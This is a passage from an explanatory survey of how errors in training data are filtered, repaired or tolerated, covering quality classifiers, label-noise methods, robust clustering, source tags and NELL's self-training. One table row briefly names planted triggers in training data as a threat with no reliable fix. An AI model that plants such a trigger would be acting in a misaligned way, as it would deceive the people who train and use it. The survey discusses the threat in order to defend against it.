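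These results suggest removing duplicate documents but recording how many copies each had. The best score, 46.1, came from taking one copy of each document and ordering the documents by the worse of two ranks, one for the number of copies and one for a quality classifier's score. This may not work on raw web pages, where the most copied text could be cookie notices. It could also favor popular falsehoods, which have many copies too.

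### Rules and quality scores

Filtering rules can remove the crudest faults from training data. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much text several common rules keep from a sample of Common Crawl. A full set of rules kept 13% of the tokens, and deduplication and a quality classifier reduced this to 2.1%. Among the individual rules, requiring at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "with" kept 50.4%, discarding documents with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases kept 45.3%, and filtering for English kept 28.2%. Much of the discarded text was therefore in other languages, which does not make it erroneous.

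Well-formed pages can pass the rules and still be promotional or shallow, so *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) places a classifier last to remove them. One of two common ways to score such pages is to train a reference model on trusted text and calculate each document's average next-token loss. Gibberish gets a high loss, but so does good text that differs from the trusted text.

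Developers can also train a classifier to tell examples of good text from ordinary web pages. Many use the DCLM classifier, whose good examples came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and from OpenHermes-2.5, a set of instructions with answers. It uses fastText, a program that adds up learned weights for the words in a document and is fast enough to process billions of pages.

Such a classifier learns whatever distinguishes the two sets, including style. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found odd scores from one such classifier and suggests that news articles may be the reason, since they are common on the web but largely absent from the good examples. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested a classifier meant to recognise educational pages. Reformatting documents in Wikipedia's style would reverse its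 decision for about 7% of them and let in pages it had rejected.

The classifiers also do not fully reproduce the labels they learn from. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on 500,000 machine-labelled documents reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 75%. But accuracy is a poor guide to a filter's value, and the reliable test is to train a model on the documents the filter keeps. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a small language model sorted documents correctly 82.4% of the time and fastText 75.4%, yet the models trained on fastText's selection did slightly better.

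### Wrong labels and wrong fields

In labelled data, a model's own confidence can reveal mistakes. The best-known method is confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang described in *Confident Learning* (2021). It works in four steps:

1. Split the data into parts, and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model judges examples it has memorised.
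2. For each class, average the probability that the models give it on examples that carry its label. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Count an example as a likely mistake if another class reaches its own threshold. If the threshold for "dog" is 0.8, a photograph labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.9 counts as a dog labelled "cat".
4. Add up these counts for each pair of classes to estimate the noise rate, and send the suspects to a person or remove them.

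The separate thresholds stop the method from flagging a whole class just because the model is unsure about it. The method works only on errors that the model can't predict. If every lynx in the data is labeled "cat", the model learns to predict "cat" for lynxes with confidence, and the method flags none of them.

Discarding a whole record for one wrong value wastes its correct values. If each of ten fields is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, only about 60% of records are free of errors. Discarding the others would lose 40% of the data to remove 5% of the values. Kubica and Moore (2002), in *Probabilistic Noise Identification and Data Cleaning*, therefore looked for the corrupted fields and kept the rest of each record. Their program learns models of clean records, of the wrong values and of how corruption occurs.

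Such models can be combined with Bayes' rule. Suppose that 5% of values in a field are wrong, that a particular value has a probability of 1 in 100 among wrong values, and that it has a probability of only 1 in 10,000 among correct ones, given the rest of the record. The value is then wrong with a probability of

(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.0001) = 0.84

A program can blank that field or replace it with the likeliest value, and still use the other nine.

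### How much dirt clustering tolerates

In *Impacts of Dirty Data*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2018) gave an early answer to the question of how clean data needs to be. They added errors to public data sets at rates from 10% to 50% and ran six clustering and six classification methods on them. The errors were missing values, inconsistent values and conflicting values. Inconsistent values break a rule, as when two students share a student number. Values conflict when, for example, two records of the same student name different cities.

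The table shows the highest error rate each clustering method tolerated before its F-measure (F1 score) fell by more than ten points, averaged over the data sets.

| Method | Missing | Inconsistent | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 32% | 22% | 38% |
| LVQ | 48% | 20% | 40% |
| CLARANS | 0% | 18% | 28% |
| DBSCAN | 30% | 34% | 36% |
| BIRCH | 24% | 26% | 38% |
| CURE | 16% | 16% | 24% |

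CLARANS, which searches for typical points to serve as cluster centres, failed on every data set once a tenth of the values were missing. LVQ did well partly because it uses labels, so it is not really unsupervised. DBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and discards isolated points as noise, had the steadiest F-measure under all three kinds of error. The steadiest classifier was k-nearest neighbours, which assigns each example the most common label among the examples most similar to it. All six classifiers tolerated conflicting values better than the other two kinds of error.

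Qi and colleagues measured sensitivity by adding up the size of every change in the score, including improvements. When they deleted the first tenth of the values in one data set, a decision tree's precision rose from 78.4% to 84.2%, and this rise counted toward its sensitivity. The total was 31.2 points, although the net loss in precision was only 19.7.

Their advice was to measure the rate of each kind of error, choose a method that tolerates the most common kind, and clean the data only until the method can tolerate the errors that remain. The journal version, *Impacts of Dirty Data on Classification and Clustering Models* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2021), calls this tolerance the "data quality inflection point". The experiments placed errors at random, so the advice is risky when errors are consistent.

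*The Effects of Data Quality on ML-Model Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022), a wider study of 15 methods, partly contradicts the ranking. It found that missing and inaccurate values harmed clustering most, while duplicates and inconsistent names mostly had little effect. But OPTICS, a density-based method like DBSCAN, was affected most by missing and inaccurate values, and k-means and its close relative k-prototypes were the most robust overall.

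The difference may come from how the studies filled gaps in the data. Qi and colleagues used the average or the most common value, whereas Budach and colleagues used impossible values, such as an age of −1. Putting the same impossible value in every gap turns random gaps into a consistent error, and the records that contain it can form their own clusters. Neither study compared the two methods.

### Which records to clean first

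When people correct records by hand, the order in which they correct them matters. In *ActiveClean* (2016), Krishnan, Wang and colleagues studied about 250,000 records of company payments to medical researchers, nearly 40,000 of which contained inconsistencies. The errors were systematic. Payments that broke the rules were more likely to have the wrong status, and large drug companies were more likely to appear under several names.

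A partly cleaned data set can be worse than a dirty one, which is a risk with the obvious approach of correcting some records, retraining the model and repeating. Suppose a scale adds 5 kilograms to everyone's weight. The slope of weight against height is still right, but it becomes wrong if someone corrects only the tall people's weights.

ActiveClean starts with a model trained on the dirty data and moves it a little after each corrected batch:

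θ_new = θ − γ (s_clean × g_clean + s_dirty × g_sample)

θ denotes the model's parameters and γ the step size. s_clean is the share of the data already cleaned, and s_dirty is the share not yet cleaned. Each g is a gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, computed only from corrected records. The new batch represents all the records not yet corrected.

The program more often selects records whose corrected versions would change the model most, which it estimates from the changes that earlier corrections made. It gives these records less weight in the average, so that selecting them more often does not bias the model. It also skips records that a set of rules, or a classifier trained on earlier corrections, marks as clean.

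A model trained on the raw payment data missed 34% of the forbidden payments, and one trained on fully cleaned data missed 3%. With ActiveClean, the model missed 8% after 10,000 records had been cleaned.

Krishnan and colleagues also compared cleaning with robust regression, which limits the influence of extreme values. They corrupted 5% of the training examples in two other data sets. The robust method lost 2.0 and 2.5 points of accuracy when the errors were random and large, but 9.1 and 10.5 points when they were systematic. The learned error detector, by contrast, stopped helping once about half of the corruption was random. As with averages in many dimensions, consistent errors were easier to find than random ones, although here a person first had to correct some examples.

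ActiveClean's guarantee covers only models with a simple loss, such as linear and logistic regression, and people cannot correct enough web pages by hand to be useful. Developers of language models still focus on the data that affect the model most, but they rank documents instead of correcting them.

### How strict a web filter should be

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* provides the best recent measurements of the gains from ranking documents. Its method, BETR, compares 10 million web documents with examples from benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, and scores each document by its closest match. A fastText classifier trained on these scores then predicts scores for the whole collection. In a comparison of more than 500 models, BETR matched the benchmark results of unfiltered data with 4.7 times less computation, and those of existing filters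 with 1.8 to 2.8 times less. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* also reports better results for BETR, with an average score of 53.8% for a BETR classifier and 51.4% for one trained on the DCLM examples.

The gain varied from 10.4 times on school science questions to 1.8 times on a test of pronouns. It came partly from choosing text that resembles the tests. On 39 other benchmarks, the same models did worse than those trained on DCLM's selection. Three filters that all improved on raw data shared only 19% of their top-ranked documents, so they can't all be measuring a single property called quality.

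The best strictness depended on the computation available. Keeping the top 3% of the text worked best at 10^20 operations, and keeping the top 30% worked best at 10^23. The fitted rule for the percentage to keep is

F = 0.00004 × C^0.25

where C is the number of operations. A thousand times more computation therefore calls for keeping 5.6 times as much text. Taken literally, the rule would keep everything at about 4 × 10^25 operations, but this is far beyond the measurements, and the text had already passed a first round of filtering.

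These experiments assume an unlimited supply of text, but strict filtering soon leaves too little. The developer then has to repeat the good text or accept worse text. Fang and colleagues found that training on DCLM-Baseline for ten passes worked better than one pass over the collection it was filtered from, which is ten times larger. They had to increase weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and limits memorisation. Repetition lost its advantage when there was too little distinct text for the size of the model.

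Mohri and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion when they allowed many passes over both filtered and unfiltered data. They trained models on 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of the same text. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. A model with 15 million parameters would probably never do better on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions. The two studies are compatible, because Fang and colleagues expected that repeating strictly selected data many times would be the worse choice if data were much scarcer than computation.

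The crossover comes later for larger collections. A model with a billion parameters reached it after about one pass over 670 million tokens, but needed ten passes over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to a collection of 240 trillion tokens and estimate that the crossover would come near 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times the computation they estimate for the largest training runs. They expect filtering to remain important while computation is limited.

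Some text that filters reject is clearly worth keeping. Mohri and colleagues found that even adding documents with their words in random order improved sufficiently large models, presumably because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. But this does not show that errors are harmless, because much of the text that the filters removed was in other languages, and the main measure was average loss on ordinary text, which hardly changes when a model learns a few false facts.

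A compromise is to sort web documents into quality tiers and repeat the better tiers more often, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. With the same schedule of repeats, the report's classifier was 1.35 times as compute-efficient as DCLM's.

### Rewriting rejected text

Developers can also repair documents with a language model. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes rewriting documents that filters had discarded and mixing the results with good original text. Compared with filtered web text alone, the mixture raised average scores on 22 tasks by 1.0, 1.3 and 2.5 points for models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It also worked better than having twice as much web text.

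Rewriting improves the prose but doesn't check the facts, and it can add the model's own consistent mistakes. *RePro* (2025) addresses part of the problem by training the rewriter to stay faithful to its source, and a quality filter then checks the new text. But a faithful rewriter preserves false claims, and the results of Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz suggest that better formatting would help those claims pass the filter.

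### Errors that filters miss

Nearly all of these methods miss fluent false statements. Suppose a page of 500 tokens gives a wrong year, and a reference model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the right year and 0.001 to the wrong one. The mistake raises the page's average loss per token by ln(500)/500, or about 0.012, which is much less than the ordinary differences between pages. A quality classifier has even less evidence of the error, because the page has the same vocabulary and style as a correct one.

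Mohri and colleagues identify this as the kind of data that could do real harm, but argue that it is rare. They searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each document supported or contradicted the right answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported it and 0.14 contradicted it. In medical genetics, the figures were 2.80 and 0.23. Of the documents that did either, 6% to 8% were wrong in three subjects and none were wrong in the fourth, world religions. The check was small and covered textbook facts, and error rates could easily be much higher for common misconceptions or planted falsehoods.

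Finding factual errors requires comparing claims with other documents or with a trusted source, as Semnani and colleagues did for Wikipedia. Comparing documents with each other works best when different pages make different mistakes. If most pages repeat the same mistake, the comparison will flag the correct page as wrong. Stale facts are easier to find if developers keep the date of each page and know when the fact changed.

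### Checking what was lost

The last step is to audit the discarded documents, separately for each subject, language and type of page. The share of good documents in each group shows where the filter makes the most mistakes. The developers of the Beam models also test their classifiers on a small set of web pages chosen by hand to expose particular failures. These pages can reveal weaknesses that a small random sample would miss.

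Training models with and without the filter, at two or more sizes, is also worthwhile because the best strictness depends on the amount of computation used in training. The tests should include rare subjects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes deliberately removing text about a chosen subject, and the resulting models improved more slowly on that subject as computation increased. Accidental losses are usually less complete, but a developer can't count on a larger model to make up for them. If performance on a subject has dropped, a looser threshold for that subject alone will restore its documents without readmitting everything else.

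## Training so that the remaining errors do less harm

Some errors pass every filter, and loosening a filter's threshold to keep data on a rare subject lets in more of them. A training method can still limit the damage, but only by assuming something about how errors differ from good data, such as that they lie far from the other examples or take longer to learn. When the errors don't fit that assumption, the method may not help or may do more harm.

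### Clustering with some points left out

K-means divides points into a chosen number of groups to minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its group's mean. With two groups and the points 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 1000, it puts 1000 in a group of its own and gives the other six a centre at 6.5, where there are no points. The squared distances then total 125.5, whereas keeping 1, 2 and 3 separate would put 1000 in a group with 10, 11 and 12 and raise the total to about 734,000. One extreme value can thus spoil the result, as it can with the mean. K-medoids uses plain distances instead of squared ones and actual data points as centres, but it also isolates 1000 here.

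Trimmed k-means leaves a fixed share of the points out of the sum. If it may drop one of the seven points, the best choice is 1000, which gives centres of 2 and 11 and a total of 4. In practice, a program starts from random centres, sets aside the points furthest from their nearest centre, recomputes the centres from the rest and repeats. This can miss the best choice. If 1000 happens to be a starting centre, its distance is zero, so the program may drop 1 instead and settle on centres of 7.6 and 1000. The program therefore has to try many starts and keep the best result.

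Trimming assumes that the user knows roughly what share of the points is bad. *Robust Trimmed k-means* (2021), a variant that also lets points belong to several groups, needs this share in advance too. García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues (2008), in *A general trimming approach to robust Cluster Analysis*, show how much the result depends on it. Their data contain two compact groups and a widely scattered third one with 10% of the points. Their method discards the third group as noise when set to two groups and 10% trimming, but keeps it when set to three groups and no trimming. The data alone can't show which answer is right. According to *Regularized trimmed Factorial and Reduced K-means for contaminated high-dimensional data* (2026), recent work chooses the trimming share and the number of groups together.

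That method, TCLUST, also addresses a weakness of trimmed k-means, which is suited to round groups of similar spread. TCLUST allows groups of different shapes and sizes but limits the ratio between the largest and smallest variance in any direction. Without the limit, a few points that happen to lie on a line could count as an almost perfect cluster.

Trimming fails more easily when the errors have similar values. If the data contain both 1000 and 1001 and the program may drop only one point, the best solution drops 1 or 12 and keeps the two errors as a cluster. García-Escudero and colleagues note that it isn't obvious whether a small, tight group of outliers is contamination or a real group.

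DBSCAN, the density-based method that held up well in Qi and colleagues' tests, requires the user to set a radius and a minimum count, but not the number of clusters or the share of errors. A point is a core point if at least that many points, including itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster, along with any other points within their radius. The remaining points are noise. With a radius of 1.5 and a minimum count of three, the points 2 and 11 are core points because each has two neighbours, and 1000 is noise.

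The radius is now hard to choose. At 7 or more, 3 and 10 are within reach of each other and the two groups merge. No single radius suits data in which some real groups are dense and others sparse, and in many dimensions the distances between points can be too similar to be useful. Repeated errors are a problem here too, because three copies of 1000 are enough to make a cluster.

### Separating a table from its errors

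Sometimes only a few cells of a table are wrong, and dropping whole rows would discard correct cells too. Suppose a table records the sales of 100 shops on 100 days, and each figure is the shop's size multiplied by how busy the day was. Two hundred numbers then determine all 10,000 figures. Such a table has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate all of it. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to find these patterns, but one badly mistyped figure can distort the result by any amount.

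Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, split the table M into a low-rank part L and a part S that is zero almost everywhere. They look for the split that minimises

‖L‖_* + λ‖S‖₁, subject to L + S = M

The first term is the sum of L's singular values, which measure the strength of its patterns, so it favours a table with few patterns. The second term is the sum of the absolute values in S, so it favours few corrections. For a table with n rows and n columns, λ can be set to 1/√n.

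They proved that this recovers both parts exactly, with a probability very close to 1, even if a fixed share of the cells are wrong by arbitrary amounts. The rank may be as high as a constant times n/(log n)². The theorem also requires that the wrong cells lie in random places and that the patterns spread over many rows and columns. A table with a single non-zero cell, for example, is both low-rank and sparse, so there is no way to tell which part it belongs to.

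The second condition excludes many consistent errors. If a software fault doubles every shop's sales on one day, the table still has low rank, and the day looks busy. *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (2010) describes the general problem that nobody can identify the split if the errors are also low-rank. A developer should therefore check where the corrections in S fall, because the theorem no longer applies if they are concentrated in a few rows or columns.

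### Why networks learn rules before exceptions

A large neural network can memorise labels assigned at random, but it often learns the regular ones first. Imagine 100 very similar photographs of cats, 80 of them labelled "cat" and 20 labelled as various other things. Early in training, the network can't tell the photographs apart and gives all of them the same probability p of being a cat. The combined push on its score for "cat" is proportional to

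80 − 100p

The push is strong at first and vanishes when p reaches 0.8. After that, the network can lower its loss only by learning details that distinguish one photograph from another, and each detail helps with very few of them. The network therefore tends to memorise exceptions later in training.

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) observed both stages in small language models trained to add four-digit numbers. They gave 5% of the training sums a wrong answer, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct answer to nearly all of these sums, though it had never seen those answers in training. After step 5,000 it began to memorise the wrong answers, and it eventually reproduced them almost perfectly while still solving new sums.

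The model hadn't lost the rule even for the sums it had memorised. When Du and colleagues read an answer from the third of its four layers, the first digit matched the correct sum about 50% of the time and the memorised answer about 10% of the time. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The model apparently still worked out much of the sum and then overrode it. Results were similar when 2% and 10% of the answers were wrong, but Du and colleagues expect the rule to break down eventually as that share grows.

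### Three ways to use the order of learning

The simplest method is early stopping. The developer measures accuracy on separate, trustworthy examples during training and keeps the version of the network from before accuracy declined. If the separate examples contain the same consistent errors as the training data, the developer keeps the version that has learned those errors best.

Small-loss selection filters individual examples, on the assumption that those whose loss stays small are very likely to have correct labels. *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls this assumption a cornerstone of many current methods. In a typical version, the network trains normally for a short time, then computes the loss of every example in a batch but learns only from the share with the lowest losses.

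To see when this works, suppose there are ten classes, 40% of labels are wrong, and the network has learned only how often each label appears in each class.

| | Loss on right labels | Loss on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Errors scatter evenly over the other nine classes | 0.51 | 3.11 |
| Every wrong label on a 3 is 4, on a 4 is 5, and so on | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Scattered errors stand out by their high loss, while an unusual but correct example could easily have a higher loss than a consistent error. If 60% of the 3s are labeled 4, the correct labels have a higher loss than the wrong ones, so a method that discards high-loss examples throws the correct ones away. Even when errors are random, the method tends to discard correct examples of rare things, as a strict filter does.

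A robust loss keeps every example but limits its influence. The usual loss for a label with probability p, −ln p, has no upper limit. One alternative is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. Its advantage follows from a sum. With K classes, the losses for all the possible labels of one example always add up to K − 1. If a share η of the labels is wrong and the errors scatter evenly, the expected loss on the noisy labels is therefore

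η + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × loss on the true labels

Some loss functions, such as mean absolute error, add up to the same total across all possible labels for any prediction. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry showed in 2017 that with such a loss, uniformly random label errors only scale down the expected loss and add a constant, so the best network on noisy labels is also the best one on clean labels. With ten classes, this holds for any noise rate below 90%. The protection is weaker when the errors are consistent. If 40% of images of the digit 3 are labeled 4, the best answer for a 3 is still 3, but above 50% it becomes 4.

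The new loss also slows learning. When the network gives an example's correct label a probability p of 0.01, the new loss adjusts the network only a hundredth as much as the usual one, so difficult but correctly labeled examples have little effect. In 2018, Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise, (1 − p^q)/q, which equals the new loss, 1 − p, when q is 1 and approaches the usual loss, −ln p, as q goes to 0.

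Robust losses suit classification better than language modelling because they can suppress legitimate variety along with rare errors. In the Sydney Harbour Bridge example, where 90 pages give 1932 and 10 give 1923, a model with the loss 1 − p would do best to give 1932 all the probability. But it would also do best to give all the probability to the most common word after "My favourite colour is".

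### Where the older results stand

Networks may not always learn clean labels first. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, where the sum starts again from 0 after 112. At the start of training, the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the right ones. This held for several optimisers and for a three-layer network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Every update in these experiments used the whole training set rather than a small batch, and Liu and Lu suggest that wrongly labelled examples can then receive a stronger push than correct ones. In such cases, small-loss selection at the start of training would favour the wrong labels.

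The same networks had nevertheless learned the rule. Even when 80% of the labels were wrong, Liu and Lu recovered almost perfect accuracy by keeping only the strongest repeating wave in each neuron's weights. This method depends on knowing that this kind of arithmetic can be solved with waves. A more general method, which separates neurons that carry the rule from neurons that memorise, helped less.

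Early stopping may also matter less than it used to. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs and 1,400 randomly labelled photographs of cars. Small or shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper networks performed best after they had memorised all the cars, and hardly declined afterwards. The pattern was similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs.

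Their theory explains how this can happen in a simpler learner, one whose measure of similarity between examples is fixed. Part of this measure captures the shared rule and part gives each example room for its own label. Let b be the strength of the second part relative to the first. At the end of training, the learner has kept

s / (s + b)

of what the data suggest about the rule in a direction where they vary by s. A penalty of size b on large weights would have the same effect. If b is too small, the memorised labels distort the rule and it pays to stop early. If it is too large, accuracy improves to the end but the rule comes out too weak. Between the two lies a value at which training to the end beats every earlier stopping point. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová don't know how deep networks arrive at something similar, and all their wrong labels were random.

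Choosing when to stop training is harder when many labels are wrong or the errors follow a consistent pattern. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tested a stopping signal that needs no correct labels. It peaks when the network's predictions are between complete uncertainty and complete confidence. On MNIST, stopping at the peak worked about as well as established rules when up to 40% of labels were wrong at random, but much worse when 60% or more were wrong. When each wrong label was the next digit, the signal peaked within the first two passes through the data, and other rules did better.

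When every training image was given a label chosen at random from the nine incorrect digits, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The labels were random except that they never matched the true digit, so the network could learn to avoid that digit.

A developer can test the assumption by checking a few hundred labels by hand and comparing the losses of the right and wrong ones during training. Stopping early may not help a large network, so it is also worth comparing the fully trained version with the early one.

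### Marking where text comes from

Language models usually train on most of their pretraining text only a few times, so methods that depend on the model memorising errors late in training suit fine-tuning better. In pretraining, developers can instead give the model information about each document's source.

The strongest result for this comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies, where putting a special token in front of the useful texts undid most of the damage from junk. With the token and 300 exposures to each fact, the model stored as much as a model trained without junk did with 100. The model doesn't need to be told what the token means, because it can learn that facts after the token recur and use its capacity on them. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest putting the domain name, such as wikipedia.org, in front of every web page.

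*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the name of the source website before each document for the first 90% of training, then leaves the names out for the last 10%, because a model that has only seen text with names does worse without them. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) used full web addresses. After 60 billion tokens, its model's average score on nine tasks matched that of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for quality or for topic and format made no noticeable difference, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that more finely graded quality scores did help, though combining them with addresses gave no further improvement.

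These gains don't prove that the models learned to discount bad pages, because an address also reveals a page's topic and style. Tags can also do harm. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with tags were worse at working out the kind of text from a short prompt. The difference disappeared with longer prompts.

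Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested more directly whether a model learns which sources to believe. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions, which stated whom each alias stood for, and on questions with answers, which gave facts about the person behind the alias. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.

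In a second stage, the model was trained on new definitions, some with each tag, and no questions. It later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. In tests of other model sizes, it became noticeable at about a billion parameters and grew with size beyond that. An exception was that the model did better on definitions with a tag that was new to it than on those with the reliable tag when asked directly for the name behind an alias.

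The model in this experiment treated a source as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the data. If most of the data repeat a misconception, the same process could favour the sources that share it. When one tag usually marked true definitions and the other usually marked false ones, and this pattern was strong enough, the model learned false definitions with the reliable tag better than true definitions with the unreliable tag. A false statement on a generally reliable site may therefore do more harm in a model trained with tags.

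### A warm-up on artificial sequences

In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues proposed a remedy for gibberish in training data. Before training on any text, the model trains briefly on sequences from 1,000 small recurrent neural networks with random, untrained weights. Each network produces its next token from the previous one and a running internal state. The output looks like noise, but each token depends on those before it, so the model can practise finding structure.

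The warm-up took 65 million tokens for a model with a billion parameters. The model then trained on web text in which random tokens replaced up to 15% of the sequences. At 15%, it needed 49% less text than an ordinary model to match that model's final loss.

Several controls show that the kind of warm-up matters. Sequences of independent random tokens helped little or not at all, and nested brackets, an earlier proposal, helped less than the recurrent networks' output. An equal amount of extra web text helped the large model only marginally. Guo and colleagues generated sequences that copied how often single tokens, pairs or triples occurred in the networks' output but had no longer-range structure. These gave almost none of the benefit. Using only one or ten networks wasn't enough, and very large networks produced sequences that helped much less.

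To see what changed inside the model, Guo and colleagues measured how much attention corrupted tokens paid to earlier corrupted tokens. In models without the warm-up, this share grew during training, as would happen if they were learning to predict noise from noise. In models with the warm-up, the share started higher but fell below that of the others within 2,000 steps and stayed there. The warm-up therefore changed what the models later learned from noisy text, mostly in the later layers, rather than teaching them in advance to ignore noise. This is a correlation, and the lower attention may be a side effect of whatever reduced the loss.

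Noise accounts for only part of the benefit. The table shows the final loss on clean text, averaged over three runs, for a model with 160 million parameters.

| Share of noise | Without warm-up | With warm-up | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.603 | 0.024 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.628 | 0.031 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.681 | 0.038 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.761 | 0.057 |

Noise at 50% raised the loss by 0.191 without the warm-up and by 0.158 with it, so the warm-up removed about a sixth of the increase. The rest of the gain was a head start that the warm-up also gives to training on clean text. When the same model trained for twice as long, the gain at 50% noise fell to 0.031. The billion-parameter model was trained on only about 1.6 billion tokens of text, a twelfth of what a common rule of thumb recommends for its size. The advantage could be much smaller in a full training run.

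The warm-up is short enough to try anyway, taking about 50 minutes on one graphics processor compared with 22 hours for the main training. It also lowered the loss on naturally noisy web pages, such as directories and advertisements. But there is no reason to expect it to help against fluent false statements, which have as much structure as true ones.

### Repairing a finished model

Many developers can't repeat pretraining and have only a finished model's internal features, the numbers it computes for each text. For them, Ru and colleagues designed a term for the training of a small classifier on top of those features. They treat the effect of noisy pretraining as a slight random disturbance of the features. Since they can't know the undisturbed version, they disturb the features t a little more:

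t̂ = t + γδ

Here δ is random noise from a bell curve and γ is small, 0.01 in the GPT-2 experiments. They then compute the average gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to its weights, once for the original features and once for the disturbed ones. The length of the difference between the two gradients becomes a penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ‖gradient(t) − gradient(t̂)‖

If a small disturbance changes the direction in which the classifier learns, the classifier is relying on details that noise could easily have altered. The penalty discourages this reliance.

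For the GPT-2 model with Gaussian noise, which had lost more than a point of accuracy, the penalty raised a linear classifier's average accuracy by 0.9 points. It also raised the clean model's average by 0.7 points, so the gap between the two models narrowed by only 0.2 points. With a larger classifier and 5% uniform noise, the average fell slightly. The penalty also improved classifiers on models that Ru and colleagues had not deliberately corrupted, by 1.6 points for a linear classifier on Llama-3-8B. It seems to be useful for making classifiers less sensitive in general, with little effect specific to pretraining noise. It can't restore facts that the model never stored, and it is designed for random disturbances, not for consistent errors that shift all the features the same way.

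### Choosing a method

The table brings together the kinds of error and the methods that suit them.

| Kind of error | Method to try | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A few isolated wild values | Trimmed k-means, TCLUST or DBSCAN | The trimming share or radius is badly wrong |
| A tight group of identical wild values | None that is reliable; a person has to inspect the group | |
| Wrong cells scattered over a table with few patterns | Low-rank and sparse split | The wrong cells fill rows or columns |
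| A whole row or column changed by the same factor | None; compare with another record | |
| Random wrong labels | Robust loss, small-loss selection or early stopping; a large, deep network may need none | Correct but rare examples look like errors |
| Wrong labels that follow a rule, in a minority of each class | Robust loss | The wrong label becomes the most common one |
| Wrong labels that follow a rule, in a majority of a class | None; correct labels by hand | |
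| Gibberish in pretraining text | Synthetic warm-up | The gain may shrink in long training runs |
| Masses of useless facts that crowd out useful ones | Source tags | Useful and useless facts come from the same sources |
| False statements from generally unreliable sites | Source tags | The rest of the data repeat the same falsehood |
| Features slightly disturbed by noisy pretraining | Gradient-matching penalty | The information is missing from the features |
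| A falsehood that reliable sites repeat | None; check against an outside source | |
| A planted trigger that no clean text contradicts | None; find and remove the planted documents | |

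## Learning on the job from the system's own answers

A deployed system receives many new questions but rarely the correct answers. It can still learn by training on its own answers, known as pseudo-labels. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes this as test-time learning, in which a deployed system changes its own state in response to what it encounters. The pseudo-labels are wrong as often as the system is, and their errors tend to be consistent.

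### The Never-Ending Language Learner

In January 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program meant to read the web for ever. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first 67 days. NELL began with 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport, with 10 to 15 examples of each. In every round, it used its existing beliefs to find new ways of recognising facts, then used these to collect more beliefs, mostly from 500 million web pages.

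Mitchell (2010), one of NELL's designers, used city names to illustrate the danger, which researchers call semantic drift. A program that starts with Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle and Cupertino learns that city names follow the phrases "mayor of" and "live in". But "live in" also appears in "live in denial", so the program adds denial to its list of cities. From denial, it learns "traits such as" as another phrase that precedes city names, and adds anxiety and selfishness.

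NELL's main defence was to learn all its categories together. Its designers specified which categories exclude each other, so a name that NELL had already classified as an athlete couldn't also become a city. Known athletes also served as counterexamples when NELL learned to recognise cities. Similarly, NELL would accept that a team plays a sport only if the name given for the team was at least a candidate for that category.

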